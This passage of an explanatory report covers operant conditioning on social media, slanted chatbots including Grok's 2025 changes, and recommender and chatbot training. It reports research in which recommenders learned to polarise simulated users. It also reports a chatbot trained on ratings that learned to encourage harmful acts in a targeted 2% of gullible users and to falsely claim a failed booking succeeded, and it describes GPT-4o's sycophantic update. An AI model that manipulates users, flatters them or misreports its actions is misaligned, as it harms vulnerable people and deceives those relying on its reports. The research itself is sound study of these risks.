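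An operator might create more opportunities by making the chatbot raise the subject itself, but users would then be more likely to notice. The operator could instead slant the chatbot's answers on many subjects at once, so that most people would encounter some of them. The experiment tested a single policy, and the chatbot had the difficult task of arguing against what each person already thought. People may be easier to influence on matters they have never considered, such as a dispute between two distant countries.

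Eight weeks is also short compared with the years someone might use the same assistant, and repetition can build up a bias in other settings. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and saw a biased AI's answer each time. Over 300 trials, they became more biased themselves. However, a general-purpose chatbot's political slant appears only when politics comes up, not in every exchange. The effect of one slanted answer may also fade before the next, since more than half of an open conversation's effect disappears within a month.

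A study of one chatbot can't represent all the others. People may trust an assistant they chose more than one supplied by researchers, and they may discuss different things with it. A student who uses AI to write essays about politics would encounter slanted answers far more often than someone who uses it for spreadsheets.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if persuasive AI worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible, because every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use it. He finds no evidence of such effects. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has already caused dramatic changes in opinion. It is weaker evidence against a hidden slant, because a change of one percentage point would be hard to detect in an opinion poll, let alone trace to a chatbot.

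### The changes to Grok in 2025

Operators have changed the political answers of public chatbots. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok, which X users can ask to reply in public conversations. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's hidden instructions. That July, Grok posted racist and antisemitic content on X after a change to its instructions allowed "politically incorrect" claims, as Shu and colleagues recount.

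Users noticed these changes quickly because the results were crude. A hidden instruction to mention the costs of immigration before its benefits would be much harder to detect, because each answer could look reasonable by itself. To find the pattern, someone would have to compare many answers or obtain the instructions.

The effect of the 2025 changes on users' opinions is unknown. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Grok was the least persuasive of seven models from four companies. However, those experiments measured how well each model argued for an assigned position, so they provide little evidence of how Grok's altered answers affected the people who read them on X.

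Grok's partisan reputation may limit its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) that a chatbot persuades people less when they have reason to think it is politically biased. Warnings about bias did not reduce persuasion in the autocomplete experiments. People may resist a chatbot more readily when they think it is aligned with the opposing party and can see it arguing with them than when it is finishing their sentences. A partisan reputation might also attract users who share the chatbot's slant, and the conservative summaries influenced conservative readers most.

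## How likes, streaks and other rewards train user behaviour

Ranked feeds and slanted chatbots influence people through what they read. Apps also influence people by rewarding what they do, for example with likes on a post. Experiments show that these rewards change how often people post and what they say in public, usually by a modest amount. Social media use is also habit-forming, and many people spend more time on it than they would like. Most of the experiments recorded only behaviour, so it is harder to establish whether rewards change what people privately believe.

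### Behaviour and its consequences

Operant conditioning is learning through reinforcement and punishment. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described the basic pattern in his Law of Effect, which holds that an animal tends to repeat responses that lead to satisfaction. Dan and Loewenstein (2019) take this law as their starting point in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*.

Skinner studied this with a box in which a hungry rat could press a lever for food. At first the rat presses the lever by accident and a pellet drops. After several pellets, it presses steadily. If the pellets stop coming, the rat often presses harder for a while, then less and less until it stops. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

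Suppose a woman posts a photograph of her homemade bread and thirty friends like it. The likes may lead her to post another the next weekend. If her friends lose interest, she will probably post fewer.

### Fixed and variable schedules

A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses bring a reward. Ratio schedules give a reward after a certain number of responses, while interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time has passed. Both kinds can be fixed or variable.

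| Schedule | When the reward comes | Everyday example | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | After every tenth response | A café's loyalty card | Fast, with a pause after each reward |
| Variable ratio | After ten responses on average, but unpredictably | A slot machine | Fast and steady |
| Fixed interval | For the first response after each full hour | Looking for a bus that runs hourly | Slow at first, faster as the time approaches |
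| Variable interval | For the first response after an unpredictable wait | Checking for a reply to a letter | Slower but steady |

Behaviour learned under a variable schedule usually takes longer to die out once the rewards stop, partly because the learner can't easily tell that they have stopped. Suppose one lever gives a reward on every press and another has a one-in-ten chance of giving one. If both break, a single failure on the first lever shows that something has changed. On the second, ten failures in a row would happen about 35% of the time even if the lever were working, so it makes sense to keep pressing.

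*Citizens Versus the Internet* (2020), a review of how psychology can help people online, applies this idea to messages, likes and dating matches, which arrive at irregular intervals and so prompt people to keep refreshing their feeds and checking their inboxes. According to the review, Jonathan Badeen, a co-founder of the dating app Tinder, has acknowledged that behaviourist research inspired its algorithms.

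Common features of apps fit these schedules to different degrees:

- **Notifications** resemble a variable-interval schedule. Friends write when they feel like it, so checking twice as often brings messages sooner but doesn't bring more of them. The comparison works best for someone who checks a silent phone, because a buzz announces that the reward has already arrived.
- **Endless scroll** resembles a variable-ratio schedule, since the next enjoyable post may be three swipes away or twenty. But a ranked feed tries to put the best posts first, which makes the rewards less random than a slot machine's. A feed with no last page also removes a natural place to stop, and this could keep people scrolling even if the posts were dull.
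- **Likes** are a looser match. Most posts get at least a few, so what varies is the size of the reward. A like is also a gesture from a particular person, and one from an old friend may mean more than fifty from strangers.
- **Streaks** are not variable at all. A language app might add one to a user's count for every day with a completed lesson. The main pressure comes from the threat of loss, because missing one day can reset a count of 200 to zero. A user may therefore do a lesson at midnight to avoid losing the streak, even if he no longer enjoys the lessons.

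### The reward-learning rule

Psychologists describe learning from rewards with a simple formula. The learner keeps an estimate of how rewarding an action is and corrects it after each experience:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the reward the learner received minus the reward it expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of that error the learner adds to its estimate. *Action or Stimulus*, a study of how people process feedback, credits this kind of model to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner and the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Programmers use versions of the same rule to train software.

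Suppose a man starts posting jokes. A joke that gets more than ten likes counts as a reward of 1, and any other joke counts as 0. He has no idea how his jokes will do, so his estimate of the reward starts at 0.5. His learning rate is 0.2.

| Joke | Old estimate | Reward | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.68 |
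| 3 | 0.68 | 0 | 0 − 0.68 = −0.68 | 0.68 − 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.544 |

The second success changes his estimate less than the first because he already expects to do well. For the same reason, the failure surprises him more and undoes most of the increase. With a learning rate of 0.5, his estimate would have swung much further, from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, then down to about 0.44.

The formula doesn't fully explain how reward schedules affect behaviour. It gives an estimate close to 1 for a lever that rewards every press and close to 0.1 for a lever that rewards one press in ten at random. When the rewards stop, the estimate for the second lever should fall to any given low level first, so pressing should stop sooner, but it usually lasts longer. Learners must therefore pick up more than the average reward, for example how long the gaps between rewards tend to be.

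### Likes and the timing of posts

In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021), Lindström, Bellander and colleagues tested whether reward learning explains when people post. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and on three forums, one each for men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening.

In their model, each user chooses how long to wait before posting again. Posting in quick succession takes effort, since the user has to take and upload more pictures. But a user who waits loses out on likes, and this loss is greater the more likes the user has come to expect. After each post, the user adjusts the waiting time to get the most likes for the least effort. The model therefore predicts that people will post sooner when likes are plentiful. The researchers compared it with a simpler model in which each person posts at a steady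 pace regardless of likes.

The learning model explained the behaviour of about 70% of Instagram users better than the simpler model. Instagram users waited about 18% less time between posts, or roughly eight hours less, when their estimated rate of reward was high. Forum users waited 8% to 18% less.

These records can't prove that likes caused the change. Someone on holiday, for example, may post more often because there is more to photograph, and receive more likes because the photographs are better. Lindström and colleagues ran an experiment in which 176 people could post memes whenever they wanted during a 25-minute session. The likes appeared to come from other participants, but the researchers controlled them. Each post received between 0 and 9 likes in one half of the session and between 10 and 19 in the other. People waited about 11% longer between posts in the half with fewer likes,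 and chance would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time.

Likes therefore seem to influence how often people post, but when the researchers sorted users into four groups by how they learned, likes had little influence on one group. People with many Instagram followers also responded less, perhaps because they were used to attention. Lindström and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people whose posts received negative ratings went on to write worse posts, whereas learning theory predicts that they would improve.

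### Likes and expressions of outrage

Likes may also affect what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh in 2018, and the other half about an airline passenger dragged off an overbooked plane. The researchers trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, combined with blame or a wish to punish.

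People expressed more outrage the day after their outraged tweets got more likes and shares than usual. If someone who usually got five likes and shares per tweet received ten for an outraged one, the model predicted 2% to 3% more outrage the next day, or 102 to 103 outraged tweets instead of 100. Brady and colleagues suggest that such small effects could add up over time and across a network, and that politicians with many followers might see much larger jumps in feedback. However, likes and shares cannot keep doubling every day, and the effect was weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer.

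Two experiments, with 120 participants each, tested whether feedback was the cause. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network, either mostly outraged or all neutral. They then chose 30 times between an outraged and a neutral political tweet to "post", with an incentive to collect as many likes as possible.

In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes. Participants who had seen a neutral feed at first favoured neutral tweets, but their odds of choosing outraged ones rose by about 10% with each round. Among participants who had seen an outraged feed, the odds of choosing an outraged tweet were about five to one in the first round, before they had received any likes. They had learned from the feed which tweets people in the network seemed to prefer, and feedback changed their choices less after that. In the second experiment, participants who had seen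 the neutral feed earned more likes for neutral tweets and increasingly chose them. A platform could therefore use the same kind of reward to encourage calmer posts.

These experiments show that people can learn which tweets are popular. The researchers supplied the tweets and gave participants a reason to pursue likes, so someone could choose the outraged tweet every time without feeling any outrage. Brady and colleagues stress that they measured the expression of outrage, not the emotion itself, and that social media might separate the two.

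### Steering choices with planned rewards

Likes come from thousands of users who aren't following a plan. In 2019, Dan and Loewenstein announced a competition to find out how well someone could steer people by planning every reward. Participants would choose between two buttons 100 times, and some of their choices would earn money. Each competing team had to attach exactly 25 rewards to each button and try to make participants prefer the button the organisers had picked. A person who ignored the rewards and chose at random would press that button 50% of the time.

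The limit of 25 rewards per button makes the task difficult because a team can't reward every press of the target button and never reward the other. It has to influence choices through the timing of rewards. A team could follow a rule of thumb, such as putting all the target button's rewards at the beginning to create a good first impression. Dan and Loewenstein call this choice architecture. Or a team could search for the best arrangement using a mathematical model of how people learn, which they call choice engineering.

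They first tried both methods on a simulated learner that followed a version of the reward-learning rule. The rule of thumb led it to choose the target 55% of the time. A fixed schedule calculated from the correct model raised this to 64%, and a program that adjusted the rewards after every choice raised it to 70%. These gains depended on the designer having the right model of how the learner learns. With the wrong model, the fixed schedule reached only 53% and the adjustable one 52%.

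Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network on the choices of 484 people in a two-button task until it could imitate how people responded to rewards. A second program then practised on the imitation and learned which rewards steered it towards a target button. The researchers then tried this program on 157 new people, who chose the target button 70% of the time.

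The program succeeded largely by hiding the other button's rewards. Suppose a participant has pressed the left button, the target, eight times in a row. He will probably press it again, so the program attaches a reward to the right button. He presses left and never learns what he missed, and the program has used up one of the 25 rewards it had to assign to the right button. In simulations, the program also rewarded the target generously at first, then only some of the time, which saved rewards with little effect on the person's choices. When someone tried the other button, it briefly increased the target's rewards to bring them back.

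Dezfouli and colleagues tested the method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when a common shape appeared but not when a rare one did. A program that chose when the rare shapes appeared raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials. In the other, people repeatedly decided how much money to entrust to the program. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the program chose how much to return. A version designed to maximise its own earnings returned a lot in the early rounds, then cut its payments and returned nothing in the last round. Another version, designed to equalise earnings, narrowed the gap between what the program and the investor earned, so the method can also serve fair purposes.

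*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) concludes from the competition's results that choice engineering was the most successful approach. Technion UK (2025), which supports the Israeli university, describes the most effective schedule as one based on CATIE, a computational model of choice. *Behind RaCaS*, written by one of the competing teams, claims that the team's adaptive program came first, leading people to choose the target 69.8% of the time. Fixed and adaptive schedules competed in separate tracks, so both claims might be true if CATIE won the fixed track. The RaCaS team's best fixed schedule reached about 64%, not significantly different from that track's winner.

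The RaCaS program spaced the target's rewards in a pattern that people could partly work out, rather than relying on unpredictable rewards. The gaps between rewards grew as people stayed with the target, and the pattern became irregular for a while if they switched. The team had noticed that volunteers liked to feel they had worked out the logic of the game. The team says it still needs to find out whether this feeling caused the result, but it might help explain the appeal of streaks, which are also regular until the user breaks them.

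Seventy per cent is a large effect given that both buttons had the same number of rewards, but the conditions were ideal for steering. Participants had no reason to prefer left or right before the game began. The designers controlled every reward, and participants never saw what the button they rejected would have paid. In the study by Dezfouli and colleagues, each reward was worth one cent. A voter choosing between two parties already has opinions about them, hears from both sides and can ask friends. Companies have one advantage over the researchers, since they can train a model of their users on the behaviour of millions of people instead of a few hundred.

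### Habit and self-control

A platform can influence people over months only if they keep coming back. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song measured how far habit and lack of self-control keep people on social media in *Digital Addiction* (2022). In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. The researchers describe the results again in *Digital addiction* (2026), a report for the Brookings Institution, a think tank.

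To measure habit, researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Over the three weeks of payments, use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group. About a fifth of the reduction therefore lasted without payment, which suggests that using social media now makes people use it more later.

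To measure self-control, the researchers let other participants set daily time limits, after which an app would be blocked until the next day. The limits were optional, but 89% of participants used them, and the whole group's use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants would have paid an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have little reason to do if they could stop whenever they wanted.

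Allcott and colleagues combined these results in an economic model and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, if they had no self-control problems. These problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

This is evidence of overuse, but most participants don't seem to have been dependent in the sense of suffering without their apps. When the researchers paid people to cut back, their well-being rose slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because they could concentrate better. Some may still have found cutting back distressing. Nobody had to give up social media completely.

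The estimates may not apply to other times, settings or people. The experiment took place at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, before short videos became as popular as they are now. Researchers helped participants set limits on their phone use, so a limit hidden in a phone's settings would probably do less. Participants also chose to join the study, although adjusting the results to match the American population made the estimated effect of poor self-control larger.

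The experiment also did not test which features of the apps cause the habit. Variable rewards may be one cause, but people may also return because their friends are there or their phone is always within reach.

### From rewarded behaviour to private belief

A man who posts angrier messages because they get more likes has learned that anger is popular, but his political opinions may not have changed. The experiments on likes recorded when people posted and which messages they chose, and the steering experiments recorded which button they pressed. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* (2026), a theoretical paper on status and polarisation, accepts that outrage and hostility towards the other side attract engagement, but describes the link between these findings and how the brain processes rewards as hypothetical.

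Rewards could still change beliefs indirectly. People may infer what they think from what they have written, which Jakesch and colleagues suggested as a possible reason why users of a slanted writing assistant adopted some of its views. Someone who writes more posts against a new housing estate because they are popular might come to oppose it more strongly. However, a 2% or 3% increase in outraged tweets would give her few extra chances to persuade herself. She also has less reason to treat a post as evidence of her opinion if she knows she wrote it for the likes. The petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are another reason for caution, because a chatbot's effect on what people signed was only weakly related to its effect on what they thought.

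Rewarded posts may change the beliefs of their readers more than those of their writers. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks* (2023), Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they felt when they posted a message, and asked other people to judge that outrage from the text. Readers thought the writers were angrier than they said they were. The researchers argue that such errors lead people to overestimate the hostility between groups. If likes encourage users to sound angrier than they feel, readers could misjudge what their opponents think, and perhaps what their own side expects them to say.

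Rewards can also shape beliefs indirectly, through habit. They bring people back to a feed or a chatbot that might change their minds, even when the rewards themselves don't.

A direct test of whether likes change beliefs would have to separate what people believe from what they post. Researchers could give extra likes to posts on one side of an unfamiliar local issue for several weeks, while a control group received the same number of likes whichever side they took. After the extra likes stopped, the researchers would ask everyone for their opinion in private, where no answer could earn approval. If the rewarded group agreed with the favoured side more than the control group did, and still did so a month later, the likes would have changed their beliefs. If the two groups' private answers matched, the likes would only have changed what people were willing to post.

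## Algorithms that learn to change their users

Apps use likes and streaks to train people, whose clicks and ratings train the software. A program that learns to collect clicks or approval may change its users, because some people are easier to please than others and the program can meet its goal either by pleasing people or by making them easier to please. Researchers have produced this effect in several simulations, but no one knows how often it happens on real platforms. The clearest real case of training on approval going wrong is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it flattered users.

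### The decision process

A preference shift is a change in what a user wants, caused by the system serving that user. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) explains how a recommender could come to cause one. The paper describes recommendation as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

In a news app, the state is the system's record of the user, such as which recent articles he clicked. The action is the article it shows next, and the reward might be 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The user's response changes the record, which gives the system a new state and another choice. By trial and error, the system learns a policy, meaning a rule that picks an action in every state. It looks for the policy with the highest expected value of:

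r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the next article, r₁ the reward for the one after that, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0, only the next click matters, and researchers call such a system myopic. If γ is 0.9, a click ten steps later counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

The record of clicks leaves out the user's interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about national politics next. Interests therefore affect later clicks, and articles can affect interests, so a system that plans ahead can gain reward by changing users' interests, even if its designers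 never considered that possibility.

### A worked example

Suppose a user clicks ordinary news with probability 0.5. He clicks outrage with probability 0.4 at first, but each time he is shown it, that probability rises by 0.05, up to 0.8.

| Showing | Chance of a click on news | Expected clicks so far | Chance of a click on outrage | Expected clicks so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
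| 3 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 3.50 | 0.70 | 3.85 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.80 | 6.20 |

A myopic system compares 0.5 expected clicks for news with 0.4 for outrage, so it shows news every time and expects 5.0 clicks over ten showings. A system that plans all ten showings chooses outrage and expects 6.2. It loses a total of 0.15 clicks on the first two showings but more than recovers them later. The two options tie at five showings, so a system that plans fewer than five ahead should stay with news. If the showings never end and each future click is discounted by a factor γ per showing, outrage brings more once γ exceeds about 0.68.

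By the end, the user is twice as likely to click on outrage as at the start. The system has no instruction to make him angrier, and its formula has no term for anger.

The result depends on how quickly people change. If each showing raised the probability by only 0.005, the tie would come at 41 showings instead of five. If people grew tired of outrage, a planning system would have no reason to show it.

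A myopic system can also cause the change by accident. Recommenders often try out different content to learn what a user likes. If a recommender showed outrage three times as a test, the chance of a click would rise to 0.55, and a myopic system would then choose outrage every time.

### Hidden incentives

Myopic training removes the reason to plan such a change, but this protection can fail. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by making better predictions or by changing its audience until the clicks are easier to predict. The audience may change because people's interests change or because people who are hard to predict leave. They call an incentive hidden if a program behaves as though it did not exist.

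They tested this with a simple game in which a program chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point at the next step. The researchers set the program to maximise only its current reward, so it should never cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

They then added a second layer of training, which ran many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Programs that had recently cooperated were receiving the benefits when the second layer compared scores, so they scored well and were copied. In large populations, cooperation often spread, even though each program still learned only from its current reward.

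Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated news recommender. The second layer made predictions accurate sooner, but it also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. The researchers had built some change into the simulation by making each article shown increase the user's interest in its topic. The simulation therefore shows that the training method can speed up such changes, but it didn't test whether real readers respond this way.

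They also tried rotating programs among separate environments, so that no program could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked well in the game but not in the news simulation.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a recommender system manipulating users' opinions to increase their later engagement. They propose comparing the policy a system has learned with the one it would have learned if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the system is exploiting its influence. Outsiders can't run this comparison on a real platform, but it is easy to run in a simulation.

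The simulated recommender gave each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, clicked left-wing articles with a probability of 0.4 and others with a probability of 0.1. Whenever users saw an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

After training, the recommender showed left-wing users articles in three phases. It began with left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed the users' views. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. Right-wing users received the reverse. The centrist user received centrist articles, because the simulation gave the recommender no way to polarise him.

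A much cruder policy did about as well. It picked sources at random for the first third of the recommendations and then stayed with whichever had earned the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the manipulative policy anyway. But the cruder policy's performance also suggests that, in this setting, a company could avoid the manipulation without losing many clicks.

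The strategy works only because opposing articles make the simulated users more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans base this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation, and they acknowledge that the rule greatly simplifies those findings. The 2020 Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources detected no change in polarisation, so real users may not respond strongly enough for the strategy to work.

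### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

A company could try to predict how a recommender will change people before releasing it. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this from records of what users saw and what they chose. A neural network learns from these records to infer a user's preferences and predict how those preferences will change. The company then simulates the new recommender. At each step, the network predicts the user's preferences, the recommender offers items, the simulated user picks one, and the simulation adds that choice to the user's record for the next step.

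Deciding which changes are bad is harder, since people's tastes also change for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues ask how well the items a user chose would have suited his tastes at the start, and how well they would have suited the tastes he would have developed if he had seen items at random. They treat the random case as a rough stand-in for natural change. If a man who used to watch gardening videos now watches boxing every night, his engagement is high, but the boxing would score badly by his earlier tastes.

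The researchers tested the idea on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. In the table, higher numbers mean the chosen items appealed more to that version of the user.

| Recommender | User as he is now | User as he was at the start | User after random content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
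| Planning ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that planned ahead raised engagement by 31% over the myopic one, but its users ended up choosing items that would not have appealed to them at all at the start. The myopic recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though less. The penalised versions maximised the sum of all three scores. With the penalty, the planning recommender kept users much closer to both comparison versions, but its engagement fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, though a company that depends on advertising revenue might disagree.

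These results come from conditions that favoured manipulation. The simulated users tended to adopt whatever tastes they expected the feed to satisfy, and the researchers chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. When they scored recommenders using the network's estimates of users' preferences instead of the true preferences, the ranking stayed the same, but the harmful recommender's total was 8.91 instead of 6.33. A company that relied on such estimates might underestimate the harm.

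The choice of comparison is also debatable. Nobody's tastes develop by watching random videos, and a recommender that kept everyone's preferences fixed would be a poor one. The penalty would apply even if a good documentary gave someone a lasting interest in astronomy.

### Whether real recommenders plan far enough ahead

According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders traditionally served users' current desires, but by 2022 companies were increasingly using reinforcement learning to raise long-term engagement. They mention work by YouTube and Meta, and Kasirzadeh and Evans report that Facebook had begun to use such methods. Carroll and colleagues say that nobody had measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice.

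A person may scroll past a few dozen posts in one sitting, so planning that many items ahead doesn't mean planning over a long period. The small size of the effect is probably a greater obstacle. In the worked example, one showing raised the chance of a click by five percentage points. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, months of altered feeds changed people's feelings towards the two parties only slightly. A learning program would have to detect such a small, slow change among all the other reasons people click more on some days than on others.

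Habits may be easier to change than opinions. Allcott and colleagues found that using social media now makes people use it more later. Companies record this extra use directly in their data. A recommender trained on long-term engagement may therefore be more likely to strengthen people's habits than to alter their politics.

Companies may also provide the longer horizon themselves. Engineers might run two versions of a myopic recommender for three months and keep the one whose users are more active at the end. If one version happened to make its users keener on outrage, the engineers could end up keeping it for that reason. Their selection would play the same role as the second layer of training in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues.

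### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up ratings

Chatbot companies can collect a more direct reward than clicks by asking users to rate replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when an LLM learns from such ratings. The researchers trained a small version of Meta's Llama 3 over several rounds. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other LLMs and was trained to give more replies like those they approved of and fewer like those they disapproved of.

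Some simulated users treated the chatbot as a therapist and told it they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. They approved of replies that encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds, the chatbot had largely stopped following its safety training and was encouraging them.

The researchers then made most users approve of good advice and only 2% approve of encouragement to act harmfully. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this small group while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. In the main version, the background text for the 2% included hints that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Users approved of encouragement only when these hints were present, so training linked the behaviour to the hints. The model still learned to treat the two groups differently when the text no longer described the 2% as gullible.

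In another test, the chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A third test came closer to a true preference shift. Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave later replies higher ratings if they went ahead and enjoyed it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, and more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this set-up is unrealistic.

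Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another LLM to remove harmful conversations worked better in some tests. In the booking test it stopped the lies, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to go to New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original.

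Immediate approval was enough to produce the harmful behaviour without long-term planning, since the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried training over as many as ten steps, the process became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The main weakness is that LLMs played the users and the researchers decided what those users would approve of. The experiments show how training on such ratings affects LLMs, but not how many real people would give them. Williams and colleagues considered a trial with real users too costly and ethically difficult. They point to a milder form of the same problem in a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led LLMs to convince real people that wrong answers to factual and coding questions were right.

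### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after Williams and colleagues released their paper, OpenAI ran into problems using ratings from real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

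OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user asks about a weak business plan, and the model drafts two replies. The honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted user approval, while the flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply has the higher total, 0.90 to 0.78. If approval counts as much as the main signal, the flattering reply leads by 1.5 to 1.3. The totals are equal at a weight of 0.5, and any higher weight favours the flattering reply, even though the replies themselves are unchanged.

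OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because some relied on the same kind of approval. In a small trial, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the user data. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

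The case supports Williams and colleagues' warning that user ratings are a risky reward, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to single out vulnerable people. OpenAI also changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and did not publish an experiment showing how much the ratings contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment.

### Other causes of sycophancy

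Two papers from 2026 suggest that preference training explains less of models' sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. In this stage of training, a model learns from people's comparisons of draft answers.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human comparisons of chatbot answers. In the widely used HH-RLHF collection, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. In a newer collection with raters from five countries, the figures were almost equal, at 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, so much of it was harmless. The exception was Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on chatbots' answers. When users there made unfounded moral claims, voters favoured the more agreeable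 answer by 23.4 percentage points.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured when sycophancy appears during training, using three small LLMs whose developers had released a copy from each stage. Before preference training, developers train a model to imitate examples of good answers. After this imitation stage, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

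However, many of the example answers were written by other LLMs that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human approval. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test this or determine whether larger commercial models follow the same pattern.

Neither paper contradicts OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. A model may learn much of its agreeableness from example answers and become even more agreeable when a company adds its users' ratings as a reward. The models Yang and colleagues studied did not learn from live ratings.

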